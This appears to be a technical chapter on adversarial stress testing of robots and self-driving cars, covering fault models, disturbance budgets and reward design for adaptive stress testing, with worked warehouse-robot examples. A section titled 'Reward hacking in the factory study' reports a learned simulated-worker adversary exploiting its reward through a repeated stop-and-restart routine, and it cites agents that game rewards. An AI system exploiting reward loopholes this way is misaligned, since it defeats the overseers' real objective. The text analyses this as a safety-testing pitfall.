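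$$q^{l}(t)=\begin{cases}q^{m}(t)-B & \text{if } q^{m}(t)-q^{l}(t-1)>B,\\ q^{m}(t)+B & \text{if } q^{m}(t)-q^{l}(t-1)<-B,\\ q^{l}(t-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the third case the arm stays where it was. With a made-up $B$ of 0.01 radians, the motor has to turn 0.02 radians after a reversal before the arm moves. If the arm reaches 0.8 m, the hand loses 16 mm of movement.

Earlier tests added artificial errors directly to the commands for the hand. Lee and colleagues object that these errors don't depend on the arm's recent motion or reflect how differently each joint affects the hand. When the arm is stretched out, a small error at the shoulder moves the hand much farther than the same error at the wrist.

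RoboStress combines the four faults into seven scenarios. One is a heavy load, which increases gravity-compensation error and compliance while the gripper holds an object. Two represent warming up, with either friction or backlash growing steadily during the run. The other four represent wear. One of these has wear in the gears, and the other three have wear in both gears and bearings, either at all joints, at the shoulder or at the elbow. Each scenario multiplies the normal strength of its faults by fixed severity factors.

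RoboStress has no learned adversary, but engineers could add one that chooses the severity factors, within limits, at the start of each run. For an arm with seven joints and four types of fault per joint, the adversary would pick 28 numbers per run instead of a new error at every step. The search would be smaller, and every failure would correspond to a particular pattern of wear or load. The adversary could no longer time its disturbances within a run, which is realistic for wear.

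### Wind, floors and obstacles

Changes to the surroundings often have no effect until they pass a threshold. Suppose the warehouse robot's brakes act on wheels that carry a third of its weight. To slow down at 1 m/s², the robot then needs a coefficient of friction of about 0.31. An adversary that varies the coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8 has no effect, however long it trains. Below 0.31 the wheels slide and the 0.425 m margin shrinks, reaching zero at about 0.22. The test can find this collision only if the engineers set the lower limit at about 0.22 or less.

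For a drone, the adversary could output either a force or a wind speed. The force of wind grows with the square of its speed, so a 10 m/s limit permits four times the force of a 5 m/s limit. An adversary that outputs the force directly could reverse it from one simulation step to the next, which real gusts do not do. If the adversary outputs a change in wind speed instead, it has to build up each gust over several steps.

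The environment should limit where the adversary can place obstacles. The warehouse robot needs 1.575 m to stop, so if the adversary can place a pallet 1 m ahead of it while it is moving, the robot will collide with the pallet under any version of the software. The pallet should either be there from the start or arrive at a speed that some vehicle could reach.

### Virtual humans in six robot workplaces

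An adversary can play a person, the most varied part of the surroundings. In the factory study with the mobile robot, the simulated worker could only walk and turn. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) had earlier given a virtual human more freedom. In simulations of six industrial workplaces, the virtual human learned to provoke dangerous collisions with robots.

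The virtual human chooses one of six walking motions (stopping, walking forward, or turning left or right by 45 or 90 degrees) and one of six postures (upright, or leaning in one of five directions). This gives 36 combined actions. It walks at 1.6 m/s, the approach speed that an international safety standard assumes for people. Each action lasts 0.2 s. Each run has up to eight actions, so there are 36⁸ possible runs, or about 2.8 trillion.

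Arm movements would have multiplied this number further, so Huck and colleagues left them out of the action set. Instead, the simulator checks at each time step whether any possible arm position would reach the robot. The check accounts for fences and other barriers, so it also finds collisions in which a worker reaches around a fence.

They did not count every contact as unsafe. A run reaches an unsafe state only if the human touches the robot while it is moving fast enough to exceed the permitted collision force for that part of the body. They took the limits from a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A danger level tells the search how close a harmless state is to an unsafe one:

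$$c_D=\begin{cases}F/F_{\max} & \text{on contact,}\\ \min\{(F_{\text{virt}}/F_{\max})\,e^{-d},\,1\} & \text{without contact, up to 1.5 m apart,}\\ 0.01 & \text{farther apart, or behind a complete barrier.}\end{cases}$$

$F$ is the estimated collision force, $F_{\max}$ is the limit for the body part, and $d$ is the distance in metres. $F_{\text{virt}}$ is the force that would result if the nearest parts of the human and robot collided. The search receives a reward for reaching an unsafe state. A run that ends without reaching one receives a penalty of $1/c_D$, which is 100 points if it ends far from the robot and one point for a near miss at the maximum danger level.

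The search method, Monte Carlo tree search, stores the runs tried so far as a tree, in which each branch is an action and each fork is a state of the simulation. At a fork, it either tries a new action or repeats a known one. When repeating, it gives priority to actions that have earned high rewards or that it has rarely tried. Beyond the known part of the tree, it picks actions at random until the run ends, then uses the result to update the values along the path.

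Each workplace had one deliberate flaw. Huck and colleagues had people from outside the project design the workplaces so that the flaws would not be too convenient for the method. They searched each workplace ten times with the tree search and ten times with random actions, and stopped after 320 runs.

| Workplace and hazard | Average runs needed, tree search / random | Searches that missed the hazard, tree search / random |
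|---|---|---|
| A worker can reach the robot through an opening for parts in a barrier. | 16 / 37 | 0 / 0 |
| A worker can walk around a pressure-sensitive mat and reach behind a fence. | 132 / 203 | 1 / 4 |
| The robot slows down near people, but could still strike a worker's head too hard. | 83 / 116 | 0 / 1 |
| A worker who enters at the wrong moment reaches the robot before it has stopped. | 15 / 29 | 0 / 0 |
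| A worker in one robot's safety zone can reach a second robot, which keeps running. | 69 / 174 | 0 / 2 |
| The speed limit ignores the extra force of a heavy workpiece in the gripper. | 25 / 71 | 0 / 0 |

The tree search found the hazard in 59 of 60 searches and random actions found it in 53, so most of these hazards were fairly easy to find by chance. The tree search was also faster on average in all six workplaces, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. For the head collision, for example, the gap of 33 runs is smaller than either method's standard deviation (46 and 113 runs).

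The advantage of tree search over random actions was larger in an earlier study by the same researchers, *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* (In Compliance Magazine, 2020). In a single robot cell with three planted flaws, random actions found the hazard in 14 of 30 searches, while two versions of tree search found it in 28 and 29. The simulation included sensor delay and the robot's stopping time. The article also notes that a virtual human's actions could include more than movements, such as giving the robot commands as an operator would.

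In the one search that failed in 2021, the virtual human had found a collision below the force limit and kept returning to it. The method can also raise false alarms because the force estimate doesn't account for the robot's direction, so a contact can count as unsafe even if the robot is moving away from the person. Engineers therefore have to replay each run and decide whether it shows a realistic hazard.

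Safety may depend on a person's route as well as on the robot's delay. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) illustrates this with a robot on a grid. The robot starts to stop when a person enters the monitored area around it, but stopping takes as long as two of the person's steps. On the direct route, the person takes two steps through the area, so the robot stops in time. On a seven-step detour, the person approaches from the side and crosses the area in one step, before the robot can stop.

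A virtual human could also do things that no worker would do. Huck excludes such behaviour with a finite automaton, a diagram of states and the actions that each state permits. In an assembly task, for example, the diagram could allow the worker to insert a part only after picking it up. The search then tries only sequences that the diagram permits. This saves time and removes absurd failures, but it can hide real ones, because people sometimes skip steps. Engineers should rule out a sequence only if they are sure it is impossible, not merely against the instructions.

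The workplace study leaves out random component failures such as a broken sensor. Huck and colleagues argue that established methods already cover these failures component by component. Analysing them separately can miss a failure that is dangerous only in combination with a worker's movements.

### What the adversary may observe

The adversary chooses its next disturbance based on what it observes. In a white-box test, it has access to the inside of the robot's controller, including the weights of any neural network. In a black-box test, it can observe the robot only from the outside. The virtual-human method is black-box because its search needs only the simulation's state and the danger level.

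A stress test is supposed to find the worst moment for a fault, and letting the adversary observe the robot's full state speeds up that search. Real faults aren't timed using such observations, but a random fault will sometimes occur at the worst moment, so the test is still fair. If the adversary represents an attacker, its observations should match what an attacker could measure, or the test will exaggerate the threat.

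*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) reports how much this restriction affects a learned adversary that briefly jams the signals of a simulated drone. The researchers trained the adversary with exact observations, with four levels of noise, and with the drone's position but not its velocity. They used three random seeds for each of the six conditions. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 0.2, larger than the average starting value of any quantity the adversary observed.

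The attack succeeded every time in all six conditions. The learned adversary needed 0.47 to 0.68 s, which is presumably the total jamming time before the drone fails. Jamming at regular intervals, which requires no observation, took 0.92 s. A simple greedy rule took 1.75 to 1.86 s, so observing the drone helped only if the adversary used the information well. For this drone, keeping information from an attacker would offer little protection. The result may not carry over to a robot that is harder to bring down.

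The adversary must also be able to observe its own limits. If it has a fixed number of dropouts per run, the number left affects what it can do next, so the state must include that number, just as it includes commands still in transit.

### Disturbance budgets

A disturbance budget limits how large, frequent or improbable the disturbances may be. For an error $b_t$ in the lidar distance at scan $t$, engineers could set the following limits:

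$$|b_t|\le b_{\max},\qquad |b_t-b_{t-1}|\le r,\qquad \sum_{t}|b_t|\le B_{\text{total}}.$$

Engineers can limit the size of each error the adversary injects, its rate of change, and the total error over a run. They can also limit how long a disturbance lasts. Each limit excludes different faults, and engineers can easily exclude faults they should test.

In the noise example, the adversary caused a collision with errors just above 0, 0.15 and 0.30 m. If the error may change by no more than 0.1 m per scan, the adversary can still cause the collision by starting one scan earlier, with errors of 0.01, 0.11, 0.21 and 0.31 m. With a limit of 0.01 m per scan, it needs about 3 s to build up the error. This lower limit would be reasonable for modelling a sensor that drifts as it warms up, but it would rule out the sudden error caused by a knock.

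A limit on the total disturbance favours short, well-timed disturbances. The three errors in the noise example add up to a little over 0.45 m. A badly calibrated lidar that reads 0.31 m too long throughout a 30-second run makes 300 errors, which add up to 93 m. A total limit of 1 m would therefore rule out the calibration fault, which is one of the most common sensor faults, while allowing the much more unusual errors in the noise example. For a bias, it makes more sense to limit its size and let it last for the whole run.

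Limiting how long each sensor dropout lasts can still allow unrealistic disturbances. Suppose that each dropout may last only one scan, and that the controller brakes after detecting a person in two consecutive scans, a common precaution against false alarms. The adversary can drop every second scan, which stays within the limit but prevents the controller from ever braking. The engineers would also need to limit how often dropouts occur, unless the robot's scanner really could fail in this pattern.

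Another way to limit an adversary is to leave some of its choices to chance. *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (2025) describes a learned adversary for connected self-driving cars that merge onto a motorway. The adversary chooses how far a car misjudges a neighbour's state, but which car makes the mistake and which neighbour it misjudges are random. It can therefore make each fault as harmful as possible, but cannot keep picking the most vulnerable car. The researchers built it for training, where purely random errors would mostly have taught the cars to handle minor faults.

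A penalty for improbable disturbances can replace some of these limits, but it requires an estimate of how probable each disturbance is.

### Faults in combination

Limits on individual faults do not specify which faults the adversary may combine. The warehouse robot has a margin of 0.425 m. Suppose its lidar may overestimate distances by up to 0.3 m and a scan may arrive up to 0.2 s late.

With the bias alone, the controller commands braking when the person is 1.7 m away. The robot needs 1.575 m to stop, so it halts 0.125 m from the person. The delay alone also shortens the available braking distance by 0.3 m, so the robot halts at the same point. A tester who tries one fault at a time would report that the robot withstands both.

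With both faults, the margin is

$$0.425-0.3-1.5\times 0.2=-0.175\ \text{m}.$$

The robot would need another 0.175 m, so it hits the person at about 0.59 m/s.

The reductions in margin add up exactly here because the robot's speed is the same throughout. If a faulty speed sensor let the robot drive at 1.65 m/s instead, this alone would use up 0.281 m of the margin. Adding the separate effects of the faulty sensor and the late scan predicts an overshoot of 0.156 m. The actual overshoot is 0.186 m because the faster robot also travels farther during the extra delay. Adding up the results of separate tests can therefore understate the danger.

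Whether an adversary that controls both signals can cause this collision depends on how its budget restricts combinations of bias and delay. Let $x$ be the bias as a fraction of 0.3 m and $y$ the delay as a fraction of 0.2 s. Engineers could limit $x$ and $y$ separately, limit their sum, or choose a constraint between these two.

| Joint limit | Worst combination | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| $x\le 1$ and $y\le 1$ | 0.3 m and 0.2 s | −0.175 m |
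| $x^2+y^2\le 1$ | 0.21 m and 0.14 s | Less than 1 mm |
| $x+y\le 1$ | Any split that uses the full budget | 0.125 m |

Only the first budget leads to a collision, although all three allow the same maximum for each fault. Separate limits suit faults with unrelated causes, such as a bent bracket and a busy network. A limit on the sum would make sense if a larger value of one fault forced the other to be smaller. Engineers who choose a formula for mathematical convenience may determine the test result without noticing.

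The same budget can also do different amounts of damage depending on which readings it goes to. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate this on a simulated four-wheeled robot that has to reach a goal and avoid hazards. When they spread the disturbance evenly over all the robot's readings, the robot strayed a little but reached the goal. When they concentrated the same budget on the readings from in front of the robot, it ran into hazards and never reached the goal. They specified both patterns themselves, so the demonstration involves no learned adversary.

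STAR, a white-box method, learns where to concentrate the disturbance. At each step, it calculates the direction in which a small change to each reading would most alter the controller's command. A neural network learns which readings are critical in the present state, and those get a larger share of the allowed change. With the study's settings, a critical reading can change by up to 75 per cent of the limit and any other reading by up to 25 per cent.

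Zhang and colleagues tested STAR on two simulated four-legged robots, with 20 runs for each. STAR reduced the reward the robots earned for walking fast and efficiently by 34 and 45 per cent, whereas random errors with the same limit reduced it by less than 2 per cent. Most of this difference comes from knowing the controller's internal workings, since the best method that used this knowledge without learning where to concentrate the disturbance reduced the reward by 28 and 38 per cent. STAR put most of its disturbance into the readings of the body's orientation and the front legs, in time with the robot's steps.

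These errors are small but unlikely to occur as real faults, because dust or a loose cable would not shift dozens of readings at once, each in the direction that most misleads the controller. The results are better evidence about which sensors need protection than about how often the robots would stumble in use.

Some combinations include a deliberate attack. *AST-SafeSec* (Kaloudi and Li, 2023) extends adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely path to a failure, to cover random sensor faults and attacks together. Its learned adversary searches for the most likely attack paths through the sensor data, both when the system is working normally and when something has already failed. In an autonomous-vehicle scenario that added an attack to the vehicle's randomly varying sensor errors, the method identified an incident that resulted from the interaction between the two, along with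 the most likely path to it.

In the warehouse robot example, a team that studies faults and a team that studies attacks could both miss a collision caused by a fault and an attack together. If the lidar is well calibrated, an attacker has to delay the scans by 0.283 s to cause a collision. If the lidar already reads 0.3 m too long, a delay of 0.083 s is enough. The team studying faults would accept the 0.3 m bias because it leaves 0.125 m of clearance, and the team studying attacks might accept a delay of 0.1 s because it leaves 0.275 m.

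"Most likely" is harder to define when one of the causes is an attack. Engineers can count how often a lidar loses its calibration, but they can't get the probability that somebody will tamper with the network from maintenance logs. If they assign a very low probability to the attack, the adversary will tend to find paths made up of random faults, and if they assign a high one, nearly every path will include an attack. They could avoid guessing by assuming an attack of a certain size and searching for the most likely random faults that would turn it into a collision.

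## The reward that steers the adversary to a hazard

The action space limits what an adversary can do, and the reward determines which of those things it learns. The most obvious reward, one point for reaching the hazard and nothing otherwise, matches what the engineers want to find but gives the adversary very little guidance.

In the warehouse, random lidar noise causes a collision on only about one approach in 24,000. An adversary that starts with random errors therefore gets no reward on almost every run, and has a 43 per cent chance of getting none in 20,000 runs. The learning algorithm needs differences in reward between runs, but this reward is the same whether the robot stops 1 cm from the person or with 0.425 m to spare.

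### Rewards for near misses

Engineers usually solve this by rewarding near misses. Suppose the adversary controls the lidar's bias $b$ and the extra delay $\tau$ of its scans, each fixed for the whole run. The robot stops $0.425 - b - 1.5\tau$ metres from the person. If the reward is minus this distance, the reward for an undisturbed run is −0.425. A bias of 0.1 m raises it to −0.325, and adding a delay of 0.1 s raises it to −0.175. The adversary can therefore learn that both disturbances help before it has caused any collisions.

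An estimated probability of collision also works as a measure of closeness. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes AVASTRA, a tool that uses this measure. After each action, the adversary earns the estimated probability as its reward if it is above 0.2 and loses a point if it is not. A collision earns a much larger bonus, which is needed because near-miss rewards add up. An adversary that holds the probability at 0.9 for 100 steps earns 90 points, so if the bonus were only 50, it would do better to avoid the crash.

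Distance alone can also mislead. A stationary robot 10 cm from a person is close but harmless, so *In Compliance Magazine*'s robot-cell study combined distance with the speed of the robot's fastest joint. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on learning from rare rewards, gives the example of a robot that has to reach a machine. If it always reduces the straight-line distance, it may end up in a dead end. Adversaries face the same problem. In Huck's grid example, the direct route gives the robot time to stop, and only a seven-step detour ends in a collision. A distance penalty at every step discourages that detour, whereas a penalty on the final distance does not.

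The hazard's definition often already contains the best measure for the reward. H-1 compares the free distance ahead of the robot with its stopping distance, so the adversary's reward could be based on the difference. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s with a person 1.6 m ahead has only 0.025 m to spare. At 0.5 m/s with the person 1.0 m ahead, it has 0.725 m to spare, although the person is closer. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*, an introduction to the field, uses the term "robustness" for this kind of measure of how close a run came to violating the safety requirement.

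### The adaptive stress testing reward

A near-miss reward leads the adversary to a collision, but perhaps a very unlikely one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how probable failure is. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) justifies this by noting that some failure is almost always reachable. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment.

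The reward has three cases:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run has reached a failure,}\\ -\alpha-\beta d & \text{if the run ends without a failure,}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, and $p(x_t\mid s_t)$ is its likelihood in the current state $s_t$. The distance $d$ measures how far the run was from a failure, and the engineers set the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

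The reward uses logarithms because reinforcement learning maximises a sum, whereas the probability of a sequence of independent disturbances is a product. Three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.01. Their logarithms are −0.69, −2.30 and −1.61, which add up to about −4.61, the logarithm of 0.01. Among runs that end in a failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely.

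This holds exactly only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1. Koren and Kochenderfer used 0.99 in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). In their longest runs (100 steps), the penalty for a disturbance at the last step is only 37 per cent of the penalty for the same disturbance at the first. The adversary may therefore choose an unlikely disturbance late in the run over a more likely one at the start.

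**The penalty $\alpha$.** This has to outweigh the cost of causing a failure. In the warehouse case worked out below, the cheapest collision costs 2.8 points. If $\alpha$ is 1 and there is no distance term, an adversary that leaves the robot alone earns −1, and one that causes the collision earns −2.8. Its best policy is then to do nothing. Engineers do not know the cheapest cost in advance, so they make $\alpha$ very large. Koren and colleagues use 10,000 for a cart that balances a pole, 100,000 for the car at the crosswalk and an infinite penalty for aircraft. (They print the crosswalk weights with a minus sign, but the formula already contains one.)

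The **distance weight $\beta$** is 10,000 points per metre in the crosswalk example, so ending the run with the pedestrian one centimetre closer to the car is worth 100 points. That would offset the penalty for 50 steps of disturbances at 2 points each. Until its first collision, the adversary therefore gains little by choosing more likely disturbances. Once it can cause collisions, the distance term no longer applies, and it can increase its reward only by making its disturbances more likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) added this term to the earlier reward so that the pedestrian would end the early trials closer to the car, which made learning faster.

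The distance term is optional, but leaving it out is risky. Koren and Kochenderfer point out that a mature system fails only after unlikely disturbances, so the likelihood term penalises every step towards a failure. An adversary can avoid this penalty by choosing likely disturbances that never cause a failure. Without the distance term, their deep-learning adversary found no failures.

Engineers often replace the log-likelihood term in the reward with the Mahalanobis distance, as *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) does. For a single error, this is the number of standard deviations between the error and its expected value. If errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the log-likelihood is minus half the *square* of this distance, plus a constant. The paper's reward subtracts the distance without squaring it, and this can change which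 failure gets the highest reward.

Suppose a collision requires errors that add up to three standard deviations. The adversary could make an error of one standard deviation at each of three steps, or one error of three at a single step. Half the sum of the squares is 1.5 for the three small errors and 4.5 for the single large one, which makes the small errors about 20 times as likely. But the unsquared distance subtracts 3 points from the reward either way, so the adversary has no reason to prefer them.

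The constant in the log-likelihood can also cause trouble, because it depends on the units. If a lidar error has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the log-likelihood of zero error is +1.4 in metres and −5.5 in millimetres. An adversary that can choose when to cause the failure would delay it in the first case and cause it sooner in the second. Leaving out the constant, as the Mahalanobis version does, prevents this.

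### The most likely collision in the warehouse

The calculation needs an assumption about how the faults vary. Suppose the lidar's bias and the extra delay follow independent Gaussian distributions centred on zero, with standard deviations of 0.1 m and 0.1 s. (A real delay cannot be less than zero, but this does not affect the result.) The adversary chooses both once per run, up to limits of 0.3 m and 0.2 s. The cost of its choice is half the sum of the squared standard deviations:

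$$C=\frac12\left[\left(\frac{b}{0.1}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\tau}{0.1}\right)^2\right],\qquad\text{with a collision if } b+1.5\,\tau\ge 0.425.$$

At the collision with the smallest penalty, using up a little more of the margin must add the same penalty whether the adversary increases the bias or the delay. This gives $\tau=1.5\,b$, with $\tau$ in seconds and $b$ in metres. Substituting this into the collision condition gives $3.25\,b=0.425$, so the bias is about 0.13 m and the delay about 0.20 s. These are 1.31 and 1.96 standard deviations, so the penalty is (1.31² + 1.96²)/2 ≈ 2.8.

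| Disturbance | Bias | Delay | Cost | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely collision | 0.13 m | 0.20 s | 2.8 | Just above 0 |
| Both faults at their limits | 0.3 m | 0.2 s | 6.5 | 0.59 m/s |
| Delay alone (over the limit) | 0 | 0.283 s | 4.0 | Just above 0 |
| Bias alone (over the limit) | 0.425 m | 0 | 9.0 | Just above 0 |

The first two rows differ in cost by 3.7, so the most likely collision has about 40 times the likelihood of the one at the limits. It is also much gentler, since the robot has almost stopped when it touches the person. The reward does not account for this difference in severity. Lee and colleagues state that they do not grade failures by severity, and that after the first failure the search only looks for a more likely one.

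A reward for impact speed alone would lead the adversary to the limits. Suppose instead that it earns $w$ points per unit of squared impact speed, in (m/s)², and loses $C$ points. The result then depends on $w$, even though the robot stays the same. If $w$ is below about 6.5, the adversary chooses the gentle touch. At 10, it chooses 0.2 m and 0.2 s, and the robot hits the person at 0.39 m/s. From 15 upwards, it chooses the limits.

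It is better to include severity in the definition of failure. If only impacts of at least 0.39 m/s count, the adaptive stress testing reward leads the adversary to the most likely of those, which is again 0.2 m and 0.2 s, at a cost of 4.0. The engineers still have to choose a threshold, but they can discuss a permitted impact speed with a safety assessor.

Stanford AI Lab describes another shortcut, adding a weighted likelihood to the near-miss score throughout the search. This may be easier to optimise than a reward with separate cases, but it can miss the most likely failure. In the warehouse, suppose the near-miss score is the room left in metres, negative if the robot needs more, and the likelihood is scaled so that an undisturbed run has a value of 1. The adversary's best choice is then both faults at their limits if the weight is below about 0.57, and a disturbance too small to cause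 a collision if the weight is higher. No weight makes the collision at 0.13 m and 0.20 s the best choice.

The result also depends on the assumed distributions. If the standard deviation of the delay is 0.05 s instead of 0.1 s, the most likely collision has a bias of 0.27 m and a delay of 0.10 s, at a cost of 5.8. Engineers who had planned to fix the network would now recalibrate the lidar instead. The AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.rewards package*, a published implementation, leaves these settings to the user. Its example for self-driving cars has a default covariance of 0.1 for a pedestrian's acceleration in one direction, 0.01 in the other and 0.1 for sensor noise. If users run the example unchanged, these values determine what counts as likely.

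Even a well-founded likelihood only ranks failures, and the most likely one may still be very rare. Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft that both used a prototype collision-avoidance system, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 of them. They took the pilots' behaviour from a statistical model based on radar data. One encounter, in which the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first warning, had a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Another had a density 12 times higher, but the researchers judged it operationally very unlikely because one aircraft was turning fast while the other was descending fast. The encounters differed in starting conditions and length, so their densities are of little use for judging which happens more often.

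### Reward hacking in the factory study

An adversary can earn a high reward without exposing a flaw. This is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a robot that triggers a sensor without finishing its job and a drone that hovers near its users for a coverage reward while its battery runs dangerously low. It also cites Skalse and colleagues, who formally define a reward as hackable if optimising it can make the true objective worse.

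Huck and colleagues met this problem when they tested the factory robot with a simulated worker as the adversary. The worker and the robot started on crossing paths, face to face, or with the robot behind the worker. The robot had no laser scanner, or one with a radius of 1.25 m or 2 m. A run ended when the robot reached its goal, when an unsafe collision occurred or after 30 seconds. The researchers calculated a risk score at every step:

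$$\text{risk}=\begin{cases}100\left(1+\dfrac{v_H\,v_R}{v_{H,\max}\,v_{R,\max}}\right) & \text{on collision,}\\ e^{-d} & \text{without contact, while the robot is moving,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $v_H$ and $v_R$ are the speeds of the human and the robot, and $d$ is the distance between them in metres. A collision scores between 100 and 200, and a near miss scores less than 1. The formula seems to give 100 points even when the human walks into a stationary robot, which is not unsafe under the safety specification.

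Huck and colleagues compared two ways of turning this score into a reward. With the accumulated reward, the worker received the current score at every step. With the maximum reward, it received only the highest score from the run, given at the end.

The accumulated reward led to a strange routine. The worker stepped in front of the robot, which triggered the scanner and stopped the robot. It then walked out of the scanner field so that the robot would start again, and repeated this until time ran out. The worker earned points for being close to the robot, but only while the robot was moving, so it had to let the robot restart. A collision would have ended the run, and the worker would have earned no more points.

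An early collision could still earn the worker more than near misses. At half a metre, the worker earns 0.61 points per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, staying there for ever would be worth only about 61 points, less than an early collision. But the worker has to discover a collision before it can learn to prefer one, and it can earn near-miss points from the first run. An adversary may therefore settle into near misses even if the optimal policy is to collide.

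This behaviour sometimes stalled the simulations completely. The researchers added a rule that ended a run if the worker stayed in the scanner field for long without causing a collision, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. They found no reward hacking with the maximum reward, under which the worker gained nothing from a second near miss unless it was riskier than the first.

The maximum reward also shortened the tests, from about 57 hours to 34 when averaged over the nine pairings of starting position and scanner setting. Huck and colleagues attribute the longer times to reward hacking, but that probably explains only part of the difference. The robot without a scanner could not have been trapped in the stop-and-restart routine, and its tests were still 19 to 29 per cent shorter with the maximum reward. Another possible reason is that runs end sooner when the worker causes more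 collisions.

The adversary with the maximum reward caused more collisions than random sampling in 24 of 27 configurations, while the one with the accumulated reward did so in only 19. This is a little surprising, since the maximum reward gives no feedback until the run is over. The maximum reward also requires some care with the Markov model. It depends on the highest risk so far, so strictly speaking the state should include that value.

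The methods that caused more collisions did not find many more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine types by direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. Without a scanner, only eight types were possible, and every method found all eight. With a scanner, the results were as follows.

| Start and scanner radius | Maximum reward | Accumulated reward | Random sampling |
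|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, 1.25 m | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Crossing, 2 m | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Face to face, 1.25 m | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Face to face, 2 m | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Robot behind, 1.25 m | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Robot behind, 2 m | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

No method found all nine types in any of these six cases, and the learned adversaries did barely better than random sampling. Huck and colleagues argue that learning still detects hazards more reliably because it finds more collisions of each type. The extra collisions would help if a flaw shows up in only a few collisions of a given type, but they add little for an engineer who needs just one example of each.

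Another way to reward near misses avoids inviting this routine. Ng and colleagues showed that engineers can reward changes in a danger score instead of the score itself. The worker would gain points for approaching the robot and lose the same number for backing away, so repeating the manoeuvre would earn nothing. If there is no discount and every run ends on the same danger score, these extra points cancel out and the best policy stays the same. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026) uses this theory to plan reliability tests, giving the planner feedback during a test without changing which test sequence is best. Huck and colleagues did not try this method on the factory robot.

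Whatever the reward, engineers should count failures separately from it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real task metrics apart from the training reward. In the factory, that would mean plotting unsafe collisions next to total reward. If the reward keeps rising but the number of collisions does not, somebody should watch a few of the runs.

### Unavoidable and repeated collisions

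Even when the adversary causes failures, they may not be useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, noticed two problems with the standard reward. The adversary tended to find collisions that the car could not have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stopped car, and it kept finding the same collisions. To address each problem, they added a term to the reward, and they tested the two terms separately on simulated cars approaching a crosswalk.

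For the unavoidable collisions, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that assigns responsibility for road accidents. The rules define a safe distance from the speeds, the response time, and the acceleration and braking that each party may use. For a stationary person ahead, the distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=v\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\min}},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\rho$ the response time, $a$ the greatest acceleration allowed during that time and $b_{\min}$ the minimum braking required afterwards. With the warehouse robot's values and no acceleration, this gives 1.575 m, the same distance as in H-1. A car is responsible if it fails to respond as the rules require once the situation has become dangerous.

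Corso and colleagues counted a collision as a failure only if the car had behaved improperly for more than a chosen fraction of the run. They also replaced the distance term with that fraction, on the assumption that a car that behaves improperly for longer is more likely to crash. (As printed, the formula subtracts the fraction, which would steer the adversary away from improper behaviour, so the sign is presumably a misprint.)

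The researchers trained one adversary with the standard reward and one with the RSS reward, then sampled 1,000 sequences of disturbances from each. With the standard reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one typical run, the car slowed down as it should and the pedestrian walked into its side. With the RSS reward, the car had behaved improperly in every recorded collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. Part of the improvement follows by definition, because the researchers measured success with the same rules they had put into the reward. Still, most engineers would want to know about a case where the car does not stop for a pedestrian.

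To avoid repetition, Corso and colleagues gave the adversary extra reward for failures that differ from those already found:

$$r_{\text{failure}}=\frac{\gamma_D}{\mu}\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}D(\tau,\tau_i).$$

Here $\tau$ is the path of the new failure, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_\mu$ are the best failures found so far, and $\gamma_D$ sets how much difference adds to the reward. To calculate $D$, they divide each path into the same number of segments, take the centre of each segment and average the distances between matching centres. They tested this term with two cars and two pedestrians, with a target of 25 failures for each search.

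| Type of failure | Standard reward | With the dissimilarity term |
|---|---|---|
| A car gets too close to a pedestrian. | 0 | 4 |
| A pedestrian gets too close to a car. | 25 | 15 |
| The second car gets too close to the first. | 0 | 6 |

With the standard reward, all 25 failures were the same scenario, in which the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian walked up to it. Adding the dissimilarity term produced two new types of failure, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25. The RSS term might have removed those 15, but the researchers left the combination for future work. The table compares one set of 25 failures with another, which is enough to show that the dissimilarity term can help, but not how reliably.

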